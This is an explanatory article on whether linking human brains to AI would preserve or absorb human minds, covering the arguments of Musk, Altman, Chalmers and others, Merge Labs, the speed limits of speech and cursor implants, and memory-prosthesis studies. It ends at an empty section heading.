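# Joining human brains to AI: would it preserve human minds or absorb them?

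## What merging with AI means, and what could be kept or lost

Some people propose merging with artificial intelligence, which means connecting human brains to AI systems so closely that the two think together. Supporters expect machines to become more intelligent than any human, and they see the connection as a way for people to keep up. The proposal builds on the brain-computer interface, an existing medical technology that records brain activity and turns it into commands or text, sends signals into the brain, or does both. Many of these interfaces use a neural implant, which a surgeon places in or on the brain. Today's implants mostly serve people with paralysis or disease. A merger would go much further, creating a lasting two-way connection in which the brain and the AI system depend on each other to think, remember or decide.

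Supporters hope that joining brains to AI would preserve human minds in a world of superhuman machines. Critics fear that it would absorb them, either ending the human mind or leaving it as only a part of a system whose thoughts and aims were not the person's own. Many smaller steps are possible short of a full merger, such as an implant that steadies a person's mood or helps a failing memory, and an argument for one step does not necessarily support the next.

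### The case for merging

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argued at a summit in Dubai in February 2017 that people would have to join with machines to stay relevant, because they communicate far more slowly than computers and risk becoming useless as AI spreads. Fortune (2017) quoted him as saying that the matter was "mostly about bandwidth", especially the speed at which a brain can output information. Live Science reported that, in the same talk, he said a computer can send "a trillion bits per second", while a person can send information only as fast as they can type. Musk thought a fast interface might solve the problems of controlling machines cleverer than people and keeping people useful.

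He described the fear behind this in an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*. *Homo sapiens* pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and he said AI could do the same to us. He also wanted individuals to have machine intelligence of their own so that governments and large corporations could not monopolise it.

Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started from the risk of conflict. Altman, in *The Merge*, a short essay of 2017, reasoned that two species which both want to be the dominant one will end up fighting, so it is better to have one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, humanity would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do.)

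Altman used the word "merge" broadly enough to include both electrodes in the brain and a close friendship with a chatbot. He believed the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. These are odd examples for an advocate of merging, since in both of them software steers the person. If these count as early merging, then merging can proceed while people lose control.

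The inventor Ray Kurzweil envisions the most sweeping version of this merger. According to Playboy's *The Singularity* (2010), his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* forecast that engineering would dramatically enhance the human brain. Kurzweil expected the non-biological part of a person's thinking to grow until it made up most of the mind. He sees this as people becoming more of what they are. "The whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers," he said on joining Subsense, a start-up that hopes to get signal-carrying nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. The headset Subsense displayed that evening was a non-working mock-up, according to International Business Times' *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*.

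*Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that society will probably accept the technology's risks, because strict limits would take surveillance and coercion on an unprecedented scale. People would then need other breakthroughs, including merging with machines, to keep their collective grasp on the world.

All these arguments depend on the forecast that machines will outgrow human intelligence, and on the assumption that a closer connection would give people a real share in what the machines can do. That assumption is open to doubt, because a faster connection to the brain does not make the brain itself faster. Musk, Altman and Kurzweil each have a role in a company that builds or plans brain interfaces.

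### Merge Labs

Altman's company, Merge Labs, takes its name from the idea. It dates from 2025, according to PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), and it announced its plans on January 15, 2026. The same day, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was joining the company's seed round, the first large sale of shares to investors. OpenAI said it was investing because brain-computer interfaces will give anyone a natural way to interact with AI. Its post lists Altman among the co-founders "in a personal capacity", with the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. OpenAI will also work with the company on AI models for science and for reading weak, noisy brain signals.

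OpenAI's post does not give the amount it invested. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) notes that Bloomberg put the round at $252 million and a TechCrunch source put it at $250 million. It also cites an earlier Financial Times report that Altman would not invest his own money. AI News cited a single unnamed TechCrunch source for the claims that OpenAI invested the most and that the company was valued at $850 million. PL Neuro had found no later round when it last checked, on November 25, 2026. Even without the exact shares, OpenAI clearly invested in a company that its own chief executive helped to found, so its account of the benefits comes from an investor.

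The founders gave their reasons in an interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Blania thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, may arrive very soon. He considers a device that lets people use it to imagine and understand more "equally important as AGI itself". Norman says that restoring a lost function and adding a new one lie on a continuum, and that the same technology serves both. He may well be right about the engineering, but someone with good reason to accept the medical device doesn't necessarily have the same reason to accept a later one that adds new functions.

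Merge Labs wants to reach many more neurons than current implants do, without putting hardware into brain tissue. It would use proteins that make a neuron's activity detectable by ultrasound. Most of this technology does not yet exist in a form that a medical device could use. According to Core Memory, no current gene therapy could spread such proteins widely enough through the brain, and Blania himself expects the work to take many years.

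### Four places for humans beside superhuman AI

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, asked what place people would have in a world that already contained AI far more intelligent than they are. He saw four options. The first is extinction, in which humans die out. The second is isolation, in which they live on with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps with one or both in a virtual world. The third is inferiority, in which they share a world with the machines as the lesser party. The fourth is integration, in which they become superintelligent themselves.

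Chalmers arrived at integration by ruling out extinction, isolation and inferiority. Extinction is plainly bad from a self-interested standpoint. He saw isolation as a kind of cultural and technological isolationism that shuts out progress made elsewhere. Inferiority may not be workable, because the artificial systems would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and human lives might lose their significance. He thought inferiority would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he still much preferred to live with them as a peer.

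This argument compares outcomes once superhuman AI exists, so it gives nobody a reason to build such AI. Chalmers also meant far more by integration than an implant. To match machines in speed and capacity, he wrote, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely", either by replacing the brain part by part or by scanning it and running the result on a computer. Either way, no living brain would remain. Whether this differs from extinction for the person who undergoes it depends on whether that person still exists afterwards. Chalmers divided that question into two: whether the result would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person.

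The critic Émile Torres accepts pacemakers, cochlear implants and electrodes for Parkinson's disease as technology that improves human life, but argues in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, from July 2026, that the merge would replace humanity with "digital posthumans". Torres also asks who would own the computers these posthumans ran on, a hard question for Musk, who hopes to break a monopoly. Much of the criticism is of mind uploading, which Altman was enthusiastic about in 2016, and it applies less strongly to an implant for memory or mood. Altman has since changed his tone, writing in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people and "not entities to replace them".

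### Four things that preservation can mean

Advocates and critics often talk past each other because "preserving humanity" covers at least four different things:

- The same person remains. Whoever wakes up after the procedure is the one who went in, and not a copy or a successor.
- Conscious experience remains. There is still something it is like to be the result; it sees, feels and thinks, and does more than behave as if it did.
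- The human remains in control. The person's own judgement settles what the combined system does, and the person can refuse.
- Humanity remains an independent population. People go on living, raising children and governing themselves without needing an AI system in order to do so.

Any of these can survive the loss of another. Experience, for example, can continue without the person. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagined a perfect twin, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself with the same conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, the same kind of experience would continue, but Chalmers would be dead. He made the point again with a scan that leaves the brain unharmed and results in two conscious beings, BioDave (who has the original brain) and DigiDave (the digital copy). Most people would say that BioDave is Dave. It is then hard to see why destroying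 the original brain would turn DigiDave into Dave, although some theories of identity imply that it would.

The opposite case is losing consciousness while remaining the same person, as a surgical patient does for an hour under general anaesthetic. The loss would be permanent with an artificial brain that kept all its owner's memories and habits but felt nothing. Someone who thinks that memory and character make the person could say that the owner had survived. Chalmers would hesitate, since he thinks that without consciousness he would arguably not exist at all.

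A person can lose control over her choices while remaining the same person and still having conscious experience. Suppose a woman has an implant linked to an AI system that ranks her options and makes the top-ranked one feel slightly more appealing. She remembers her whole life and feels that each choice is hers, but the system is making many of them.

Suppose every adult merges and remains the same conscious person, with a working veto over the machine. If their children cannot learn or earn a living without the link, and a handful of companies run it, humanity is no longer an independent population, even though no individual has been harmed in any of the other three ways. Conversely, a failed upload would kill a single volunteer without making anyone else less independent.

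The arguments for merging depend on preserving different items from this list. Musk's hope of solving the control problem fails unless the human stays in control. Altman's single team could hold together even if its human members no longer made any decisions. Chalmers prefers integration, but it would be worth little to him unless the person and their experience both survived. Torres's worry would remain even if both did.

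### Recording, stimulation and the closed loop

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. A device records these pulses through nearby electrodes, and software trained to match patterns of pulses to intentions turns them into a cursor movement or a word. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, a quadriplegic man from Arizona, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. A robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that directs movement, and he now moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go. The implant reads his intended movements and passes them to a computer, so Ashlee Vance's claim in LIFE magazine's *The Merge* that Arbaugh would have AI fused right into his brain is too strong.

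Stimulation sends energy into the brain tissue, usually a small electric current, which changes how the neurons there fire. Karl Deisseroth, who shares the 2026 Nobel Prize in medicine for work on switching nerve cells on and off with light, said that today's interfaces mostly use electricity and that only some of them stimulate as well as record. Interfaces could in principle use light instead, but he expects that to take a while, according to Inside BCI's *Nobel laureate Karl Deisseroth says light-based brain-computer interfaces will take a little* (2026).

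A closed-loop device measures brain activity and adjusts its own stimulation in response, much as a thermostat turns up the heating when a room cools. A device without such a loop keeps the same settings, whatever the brain is doing, until someone changes them. A closed-loop device can save its pulses for when the brain needs them, but neither the patient nor the doctor approves each adjustment.

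### Six cases

Six devices, from a modest implant to the end of the biological brain, make the questions concrete.

| Case | What it does | Direction of signals | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads brain activity only | Out | A paralysed man moves a cursor |
| B | Helps learning or memory | In, often also out | Timed pulses help a student retain new words |
| C | Regulates mood | In, often also out | Pulses start when the device detects a slide into low mood |
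| D | Reads an instruction and hands it to an AI agent | Out | A user imagines speaking a request, and the agent carries it out |
| E | Links the brain constantly to an outside AI | Both ways | A half-formed question goes out, and an answer arrives like a memory |
| F | Replaces the brain gradually | Within the brain, or between brain and computer | Artificial parts take over from neurons one by one |

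Case A exists. Neuralink's devices are still experimental, but China's regulator has approved Neuracle's implant, which was the only approved implanted brain-computer interface in July 2026, according to Yicai's *Nearly 600 Million Yuan Raised in Half a Year* (Qian, 2026). Case B exists only in research, mostly with patients who already had electrodes implanted for epilepsy. Nobody sells an implant that helps a healthy person learn. Case C has gone further. In clinical trials, surgeons have treated severe depression with deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes to deliver current to a chosen site.

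Case D has only recently appeared, as a prototype. On October 29, 2026, Neuralink described a 72-hour session in which its engineers tried out new features with a participant in its speech-restoration study. According to NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación*, one feature lets a user think of saying "Hey Neuralink" together with a task to start an agent that runs on Grok, the AI model from Musk's AI company. The implant does no more than in case A, but an AI system now has some freedom in how it carries out the user's intention.

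Of the six cases, E is the first that would count as a merger. Nobody has built it, though Merge Labs and Neuralink both name something like it as a long-term aim. Case F is a thought experiment. In Chalmers's version, tiny machines enter the brain, and each learns to imitate one neuron and then replaces it, until no neurons are left. He considered this the safest way to leave the brain behind, because the person could stay conscious throughout.

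## How closely a device joins brain and machine

Companies often advertise an implant by its number of electrodes, but that number only partly determines how closely the implant joins brain and machine. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three meanings of "bandwidth". The first is hardware capacity, or how many places the device can record from or stimulate. The second is how many different brain states software can distinguish in the signals. The third is how fast a person can use the connection to choose a message and confirm that it is the one they meant.

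That rate of use is the information rate, which engineers measure in bits per second. One bit answers one yes-or-no question. Someone who picks one of four equally likely buttons each second sends two bits a second, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the button. Delay also matters. Paradromics, an American implant company, warns that a decoder can score well by collecting a long block of brain activity and working backwards through it, which is too slow for conversation.

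### From electrode to text

Speech implants turn brain signals into sentences in several steps. Electrodes in the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx pick up spikes, the brief pulses of nearby neurons, while the user tries to speak. Electronics count the spikes at each electrode every few hundredths of a second. A decoder, software trained on the user's own brain activity, converts the counts into probabilities for phonemes, the sounds that make up words. A language model then finds likely words for those sounds, and a screen or synthetic voice presents the sentence.

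In March 2022, a Stanford surgeon implanted four small sensors in the brain of Pat Bennett, who has ALS, a disease that gradually destroys the neurons controlling movement. To train the decoder, she tried to repeat 260 to 480 sentences in each of about 25 four-hour sessions, according to UA.News' *Brain implant helped woman communicate 62 words per minute*. The decoder learned to recognise 39 phonemes. It got 9.1% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and 23.8% wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000.

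A later system, from the University of California, Davis, relied more on language models. *A Lost Voice Regained* explains that the system listed the 100 most likely sentences for a run of sounds, ranked them partly by the probability that a large language model gave them, and spoke the top one in a copy of the patient's old voice. So the text comes partly from the patient's brain and partly from the statistics of English. A very unusual sentence is presumably more likely to come out wrong.

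The user still has to try to say something. In September 2026 Neuralink showed Kenneth Schock, a man with ALS, imagining that he was speaking, and a synthetic version of his former voice said "I love you". The implant picked up the signals his brain was sending to his tongue and larynx. It does not pick up spontaneous thoughts or memories, according to *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026), on the Russian site iXBT.

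### Why stimulation is cruder

Sending information into the brain is much harder than reading it out. A speech decoder only has to identify which of a known set of sounds the user is attempting, and it can miss most of the neurons involved and still get the word right. A stimulating electrode has to produce activity the brain can use, but its current spreads through the tissue and activates many neighbouring cells together that would normally fire at different times and for different reasons.

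Implants for blindness carry far less detail than the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. An implant might produce 100 tiny flashes of light. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, report that after decades of work on retinal implants every patient was still legally blind. The main companies had gone out of business, leaving their hardware in people's eyes. Neuralink wants to try a vision implant called Blindsight. In January 2026 Musk said that it was ready to launch once regulators approved it, and that its resolution might be low at first, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* (2026).

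Direct messages between brains have been simpler still. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, in which two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a block. A third person, who could not see the screen, received each decision as a yes or no through magnetic pulses over the visual part of the brain.

An implant can have a large effect on a person while carrying almost no information. Deep brain stimulation, for example, can calm a tremor by changing the activity of a whole circuit, without sending separate signals to individual neurons.

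### Today's devices

Four of the best-known implants record brain activity but do not stimulate it. The table below compares them with the device Merge Labs is planning.

| System | Where it sits | Electrodes | Direction of signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | Fine threads inside the cortex | Over 1,000 | Out |
| Paradromics Connexus | Short needles inside the cortex | 421 | Out |
| Synchron Stentrode | Inside a blood vessel beside the motor cortex | 16 | Out |
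| Neuracle NEO | On the membrane that covers the brain | 8 | Out |
| Merge Labs (planned) | Ultrasound device, with proteins added to neurons | None in brain tissue | Both ways, as an aim |

Electrodes inside the cortex can pick up single neurons. Those in a blood vessel or on the brain's covering pick up the combined activity of large numbers of neurons, but require less invasive surgery. Synchron's surgeons, for example, reach the brain through a vein in the neck without opening the skull.

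Very few people have these devices. Neuralink counted 21 participants in January 2026, seven of them in Britain according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. A news aggregator, AiSeek, reported in *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) that by late November the number had passed 30 and the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the company's first pivotal trial, the large trial a maker needs before it can apply to sell a device. Synchron implanted ten people in its first two trials, and Paradromics made its first recording in a person in 2025, during surgery for epilepsy. Neurotech Reports' *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025) hesitated to name a market leader because the companies had so little revenue.

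### How fast the implants are

The first decoder to turn brain activity into speech for a paralysed person appeared in 2021 and had a vocabulary of 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* (2024). Two much faster systems followed in August 2023. Bennett reached 62 words a minute at Stanford, and a woman severely paralysed by a stroke reached 78 with a device from Edward Chang's team in San Francisco. Both systems got about one word in four wrong.

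Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, has used the Davis system at home for two years, communicating nearly 2 million words at an average of 56 a minute. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that the system got over 99% of words right in controlled tests, and that Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes how he can also fix mistakes with a cursor, so he decides whether the text says what he meant. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

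On October 28, 2026, Neuralink announced that one participant had reached 75 words a minute within a week, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and 5.8% of words wrong. iXBT noted in *«Телепатия»* (2026) that the company likened this to ordinary conversation but gave no direct comparison. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) cautions that the result has no scientific or regulatory certification, while other groups publish theirs in peer-reviewed journals. If the result holds up, it will combine the speed of 2023 with far fewer mistakes, without setting a new speed record.

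Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute is roughly 7.5 bits a second, before any deduction for errors. At about six characters a word, counting the space, 75 words a minute is 7.5 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. By the same calculation, everything Harrell communicated in two years would fit into about 1.5 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photos.

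Cursor control has sped up more clearly. In *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (2017), three people typed at 1.4 to 3.7 bits a second, and two of them had managed less than 1 in an earlier study. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), Neuralink says an able-bodied person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits a second. The company also reports that several of its participants have reached that range, and that one of them exceeded it in his first week.

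Scores from different tests are hard to compare, though. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, an ordinary mouse scored only about 5 to 6 bits a second, and the Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, scored less than half a bit.

### Is the brain itself the limit?

Two days after Neuralink's announcement, Musk wrote that the implant's output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Zheng and Meister give a reason to doubt this. They estimate that human behaviour conveys information at only about 10 bits a second, whatever the task, even though the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

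To measure a behaviour, they count the outcomes that a person can choose between in a given time. They ignore variations that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist hits a key. An expert typist at 120 words a minute produces 10 bits a second, using their slightly lower count of five characters a word. Professional players of the video game StarCraft also produce about 10. People memorising strings of binary digits take in about 5, and a champion memorising a shuffled pack of cards took in nearly 18.

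Slow fingers do not seem to explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so specifying one takes 65 bits. In a record solve, the competitor studied the cube for around 5.5 seconds, taking in about 12 bits a second with little movement. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, measured how quickly people can select and prioritise information and found an even lower rate of 3 to 4 bits a second.

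People feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they can express. Zheng and Meister call this feeling "the Musk illusion". They think it is misleading because a person could have any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second but will have only one. They predict that Musk's own brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well.

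The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own table includes 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and up to 50 for recognising objects. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that they had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including these would raise the total enormously. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and a merger is supposed to speed up conscious choices.

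Matt Angle runs Paradromics and so has an interest in high-capacity implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a detailed picture to read the few characters on a number plate. An implant may likewise need many electrodes to extract a slow message. Angle also argues that counting decisions leaves out experience. A player who throws a basketball left when shown a cat and right when shown a dog makes a one-bit choice each time, but seeing the picture and making the shot involve far more information and are what make the game fun. These are good reasons to build high-capacity interfaces for people who want to see or move again, but they do not show that anyone would think faster. Angle himself accepts a range of 10 to 50 bits a second for human behaviour.

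Jiang points out that all the estimates come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they don't show whether a faster stream of plans or meanings exists inside the brain. Even the speedcuber has to turn the cube to show what she took in. Nobody has measured such a stream, and Jiang doubts that it runs thousands of times faster than behaviour, because brains evolved to control bodies and the brain's timing matches what muscles can do.

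### Would a faster implant help?

A faster implant would help someone who cannot speak. To help a healthy person, it would have to be faster than speech, which comfortably reaches 160 words a minute, more than twice Neuralink's reported speed. Even if the real limit is 50 bits a second, that is only about seven times what Neuralink reports, and far below the trillion bits a second sent by the computer in Musk's comparison. Jiang expects better hardware to keep reducing errors and delays, but the time a person takes to form the next intention would increasingly limit the speed.

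There are two ways around this. One is to use a few bits to start many actions. With Neuralink's link to the Grok agent, for example, a user names a task and the software works out the steps. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person telling a robot, "Siri: sip beer". But anyone who can talk or type can already give such an order without surgery, and the AI system supplies the details in either case.

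The other way is to send more than the user has decided to say. An implant with more electrodes could pick up words she is still considering, actions she is about to cancel, or an emotion she has told nobody about. This would raise the number of bits leaving her brain. Jiang counts this information as communication only after the user has selected and confirmed it, so past a certain point the extra speed reduces her control over what is sent.

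The two halves of the brain exchange signals without any such approval. The corpus callosum, the main connection between them, has roughly 200 million nerve fibres, or about 200,000 for every electrode in a Neuralink implant. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits a second. If every fibre carried that much independently, the corpus callosum would carry 2 billion bits a second, though the true figure is probably far lower because many fibres carry overlapping signals.

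The limit of 10 bits a second applies to what a person does deliberately. It need not apply to signals passing between brain areas, and this is the strongest argument for a full merger. The philosopher Paul Churchland suggested over forty years ago that an implant could convert brain activity into microwaves and let two people exchange it as freely as the two hemispheres of one brain do. An AI system joined to the brain in this way could exchange information faster than speech and typing allow, but it would also exchange signals that the person had never chosen to send or agreed to receive.

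The brain's ability to adapt matters as well as the number of fibres. Zohny and Savulescu note that people born without a corpus callosum have relatively few problems, because their brains adapt by using other routes. A device might similarly need fewer connections than the corpus callosum has, if the brain had years to adapt to it.

### Degrees of merger

Zohny and Savulescu consider bandwidth, among other things, when they ask how far two people's minds have merged. They start with an imaginary patient, Sarah, who exchanges simple messages with her partner through headbands that read brain activity. An implant warms her palm when he pictures holding her hand. The two have barely merged, since either can take the equipment off. The most extreme case is a "singular duo", two people who share one stream of thought and apparently one experience.

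Several of Zohny and Savulescu's factors concern shared thinking, shared experience and the amount of information that passes between the two. Others concern the merger's speed and duration. A sudden merger could cut a person's links of memory, intention and character with her earlier self, while a gradual one might keep them. A long, stable merger is deeper than a brief one. They also consider how much voluntary control each person keeps, since less control suggests a deeper merger. Two other factors are interdependence, such as whether recalling a certain memory takes both brains, and self-identification, which is whether the people see themselves as parts of one merged mind.

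They wrote about two consenting humans and deliberately left AI aside, so applying their factors to AI extends their work, and the factors fit badly in places. Two people can share an experience only because both have experiences, and nobody knows whether an AI system does. Two brains might also come to need each other equally, whereas an AI system with millions of users would work just as well after any one of them disconnected.

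With those reservations, the six cases compare as follows, from the modest implant to the replaced brain. The entries are judgements. Neither E nor F exists, so their entries are based on how the cases are defined.

| Factor | A: reads only | B: memory | C: mood | D: AI agent | E: constant AI link | F: gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cognition | None | Slight | Slight | Some | High | Complete |
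| Shared experience | None | None | None | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bandwidth | Low | Low | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
| Speed of onset | Days to weeks | Unclear | Can be sudden | Days to weeks | Unknown | Slow by design |
| Duration | Hours a day | Short bursts | Always on | Per request | Always on | Permanent |
| Voluntary control | High | Partial | Low from moment to moment | High at first, then partial | Uncertain | No partner to refuse |
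| Interdependence | Low | Some, for memory | Some, for mood | Low | High | Complete, until no neurons are left |
| Self-identification | A tool | Unclear | The mood may feel like one's own | An assistant | High if answers feel like memories | Probably complete |

Case F fits the scheme least well, because the artificial parts belong to the person's own brain and there is no second mind to merge with. The mood implant in Case C carries less information than a speech implant, but it comes closer to a merger on duration, control and self-identification, because it works all day without prompting the user and its effects may feel like the person's own. Musk's remark that the matter is "mostly about bandwidth" therefore leaves out much of what makes a connection close. Comparing when two implants act and whether their users can tell would be more informative than comparing their bandwidth.

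## What an implant for learning would and would not change

With the memory implant of case B, the person still reads the word or sees the face as usual, and the device only has to help the brain remember it. Several research groups have tested this idea in patients, most of them with epilepsy, and measured modest improvements in memory. There is very little evidence that healthy people would improve too.

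### How a memory forms

Psychologists divide memory into three stages. In encoding, the brain turns an experience into a pattern of activity. In consolidation, it makes that pattern last. In retrieval, it brings the pattern back when the person needs it.

Much of the early work of forming a memory happens in the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each half of the brain. An area called CA3 links the parts of an experience together and passes signals to its neighbour, CA1, which sends them on to other areas. According to *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a review from May 2026, these brief patterns of activity gradually become long-term memories as the brain reactivates them and strengthens the connections involved. Sleep also helps this process. According to *Making memories last using the peripheral effect of direct current stimulation*, individual connections need minutes to hours after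 learning to strengthen.

An implant could strengthen a pattern during encoding, coordinate brain activity during sleep, or help with recall. Researchers have concentrated on encoding, so most of their devices would not help a person remember lessons they have already forgotten.

### A prosthesis for the hippocampus

The most ambitious of these devices is the hippocampal prosthesis, which teams at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and the University of Southern California developed with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* defines it as a closed-loop system that bypasses damaged parts of the hippocampus. To do that, as *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains, it has to recreate the output that the damaged part would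 have produced, so that the next area can carry on as usual. It works in three steps:

1. The patient does a memory test while fine electrodes record individual neurons in CA3 and CA1.
2. Software fits a model to the trials that the patient got right. For each CA1 neuron, the model adds up the effects of recent CA3 spikes, the after-effects of the neuron's own spikes and some random noise. When the total crosses a threshold, the model predicts a spike.
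3. In a later session the patient looks at a new image. The model takes in the CA3 activity of that moment and predicts which CA1 neurons should fire and when. The device then sends small pulses into CA1 in the predicted pattern.

Tests in eight patients confirmed that the model could accurately predict CA1's spikes from CA3's, according to *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review from August 2026.

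Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried the whole system on epilepsy patients. Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes two tests. In the first, eight patients looked at a simple image, waited while the screen went blank, and then picked the image out of four or five. They did 37% better with stimulation than at baseline. In the second, they saw distinctive photographs and had to recognise them among new ones up to 75 minutes later. They did 35% better on this test.

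Percentages like these are relative to the patient's starting score. A larger study from the same teams, *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022), gives the scores themselves. It analysed 25 people with epilepsy, some of whom had also had head injuries. Twelve patients with impaired memory recognised the right image in 61.9% of trials without stimulation and 75.5% with it, a relative gain of 22%. Twelve with normal memory went from 76.1% to 83.0%, a relative gain of 9.1%. Their gain may be smaller partly because people who already remember most of the images have less room to improve.

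Some of the 2022 patients received a simpler kind of stimulation, a fixed pattern for each category of image. It always made memory for pictures of buildings worse. The researchers thought they had defined the category badly, so they left it out of the analysis. They may have been right about the category, but leaving it out makes the average gain look larger.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the fixed patterns. They tested 14 patients, 12 of whom had also been in the 2022 study, on animals, plants, tools, vehicles and, this time, buildings. Stimulation significantly improved memory in nine of the 67 combinations of patient and category and worsened it in five. Among patients who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of the six with impaired memory improved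 in at least one category, while none of the four with intact memory improved in any.

That last result comes closest to a test of a healthy person, and it is discouraging but weak. Each patient saw only six or seven images per category with the matching pattern. The researchers put the statistical power at about 10%, so the test would detect a real effect only about one time in ten. It could easily have missed a benefit for people with good memories.

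The pattern of the pulses seems to matter. Five of the 14 patients also received random pulses on some trials, and all five remembered less than they did with no stimulation. An earlier study cited in the 2024 paper found that stimulating the hippocampus at a fixed frequency worsened memory by 20% to 50%.

### Waiting for a lapse

Another approach is to stimulate the brain only when it is learning poorly. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) tested this on 25 epilepsy patients in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*. For each list, the patients saw 12 common nouns one at a time, did sums for 20 seconds, and then had 30 seconds to recall as many of the nouns as they could.

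For at least three sessions, the researchers recorded each patient's brain activity without stimulating it. They used the recordings to train software to recognise the patient's brain activity before remembering or forgetting a word. In later sessions, the software estimated the chance of recall for each word as the patient studied it. If the estimate fell below 50%, the device delivered half a second of current. On half of the test lists, the software made its estimates but the device stayed off, so the researchers could compare stimulated words with similar words that received no stimulation.

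Electrically stimulating the left lateral temporal cortex, an area on the side of the brain, raised patients' chance of recalling a word shown during stimulation by 15% in relative terms. Stimulating other areas did not help. Given one word that a patient later remembered and one that she forgot, the software would have rated the remembered word as more likely to be recalled only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

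A 15% gain means about one extra word every four lists of 12, because the 15% applies only to words the patient would have recalled anyway. The patients who received current in the temporal cortex normally recalled 26.1% of the words, or about 3.1 per list. The device acted on roughly half the words, which would account for about 1.6 of those 3.1, and 15% of 1.6 is about 0.24 words per list. This estimate is probably a little high, because the device picked out words that the patient was more likely to forget.

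But Ezzyat and colleagues found that patients also remembered more of the unstimulated words on either side of a stimulated one. If the whole list benefited equally, the gain would be about 0.47 of a word per list, or roughly one extra word every two lists. Either way, a patient who recalled 3.1 words before would now recall between 3.4 and 3.6.

Later work supports this result and narrows the conditions under which it holds. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects* reports that, in 47 patients, stimulation improved memory when the electrodes were near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, from March 2026, again found better recall when the device responded to signs of poor encoding. Its review of earlier work stresses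 that the benefit depends on this timing.

Michael Kahana, the senior researcher on the 2018 study, and his colleagues used the same approach in people with traumatic brain injury. These patients recalled 19% more words from lists with stimulation than from lists without it, according to *Traumatic Brain Injury and Neuromodulation Techniques in Rehabilitation*. For someone who normally remembers three words, that is just over half an extra word.

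### Sleep and the injured brain

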